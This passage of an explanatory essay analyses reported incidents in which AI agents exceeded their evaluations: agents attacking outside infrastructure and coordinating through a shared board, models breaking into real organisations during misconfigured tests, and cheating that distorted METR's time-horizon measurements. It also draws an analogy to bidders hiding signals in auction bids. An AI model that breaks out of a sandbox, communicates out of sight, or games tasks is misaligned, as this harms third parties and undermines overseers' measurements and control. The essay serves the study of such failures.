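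Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, so Graber chose a distribution of beliefs that made the curves fit. The same incident also guided the revisions. The match to five features is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new incident. The difference in remaining computing budget deserves more weight than the other four features, because Graber never fitted the model to it. Attackers had a median of 26.2 hours left when they reached the board, compared with 6.8 hours for agents that did not attack.

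### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic disclosed a second case in July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

Here too, the models had more options than the evaluations' designers intended. But the misconfiguration makes the models' motives harder to infer. A model might break into a real system because it ignores a limit, or because it mistakes the system for part of the exercise. Better incentives could help with the first problem, while the second calls for a correct set-up and clear instructions. The two can occur together if a mistake in the set-up gives a model an opportunity that it knows it should not use.

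### A measurement that depended on cheating

Unexpected behaviour can also make a measurement unreliable even when it causes no outside damage. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

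To see why the scoring rule matters, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It completes 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails the other 30.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 40% | Below 20 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 57% | Above 20 hours |
| Counts it as success | 70% | Above 20 hours |

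None of these rules shows what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, though it may just have found cheating easier. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out those attempts changes the mix of tasks, which matters if the model cheats more often on the hard ones.

An overseer who sets permissions according to measured ability therefore faces the same problem. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so the choice of scoring rule could matter more than the difference between two models. Collecting more attempts of the same kind would not show which rule to use.

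### Messages in the digits of a bid

People have also used mechanisms in ways the designers didn't intend. In the 1990s, the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned licences to use parts of the radio spectrum. It offered many licences at once over a series of rounds, and bidders could see one another's bids. *Collusive Bidding* (2000), by the economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz, examines how some bidders used those bids to communicate.

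In the best-known case, the telephone companies US West and McLeod were competing for licence 378, which covered Rochester, Minnesota. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa on which McLeod was the highest bidder. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, so the final digits stood out. McLeod could tell from the digits which licence US West wanted, and from the bids themselves that US West could make it pay more elsewhere. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

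The rules allowed each bid. The designers had planned for bidders to choose any amount, but had treated the amount only as a price. A bidder could also use it as a message, and its rival could respond in the next round. US West didn't need to add a participant or disguise its identity, unlike a bidder that enters under several names.

The regulator responded by limiting bidders to a short list of amounts, so they could no longer put a licence number in the final digits. But they could still choose which licence to bid on. A company could punish a rival by raising the price of a licence the rival wanted, even without a code to explain why. The restriction stopped the signalling method the regulator had seen, but bidders still had an incentive to help one another avoid high prices.

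Observers also knew more about the participants' aims in the spectrum case than in the AI incidents. Companies bid to obtain licences cheaply, so avoiding competition had an obvious benefit. In ExploitGym, investigators had to infer the agents' motives from their written reasoning and actions.

### How often, and why

ExploitGym's isolation failed, and that one case is enough to show that the designers assumed too small a set of actions, even if such failures are rare. But an overseer can't use one case to estimate how often isolation will fail in other tests.

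Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 were attackers, but this 58 per cent share should not be read as the chance that an agent will attack an outside company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which never found the board. Those that did were mostly copies of one model, reading the same messages and using the same discoveries, so they are closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 independent trials.

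Public cases are also a selected sample, because developers can disclose only the incidents they notice and have little to report from tests where nothing went wrong. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. An incident that left fewer traces might have gone unnoticed.

The evidence suggests that both the set-up and what the model had learned contributed. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT service could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI had also left its monitors of written reasoning off. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

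But OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication had also increased during such a run. These trends suggest that the model started the test with tendencies that another model might have lacked. They don't show how much each tendency contributed to the attack, because the training also changed the model's abilities.

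METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address its causes. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

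Controlled comparisons could separate some of the causes. Researchers could run the same model with and without impossible tasks, or with and without a way to communicate, and then repeat the tests with models from earlier in training. OpenAI's comparison with the ChatGPT set-up was a partial test of this kind, but it changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't show which made the difference.
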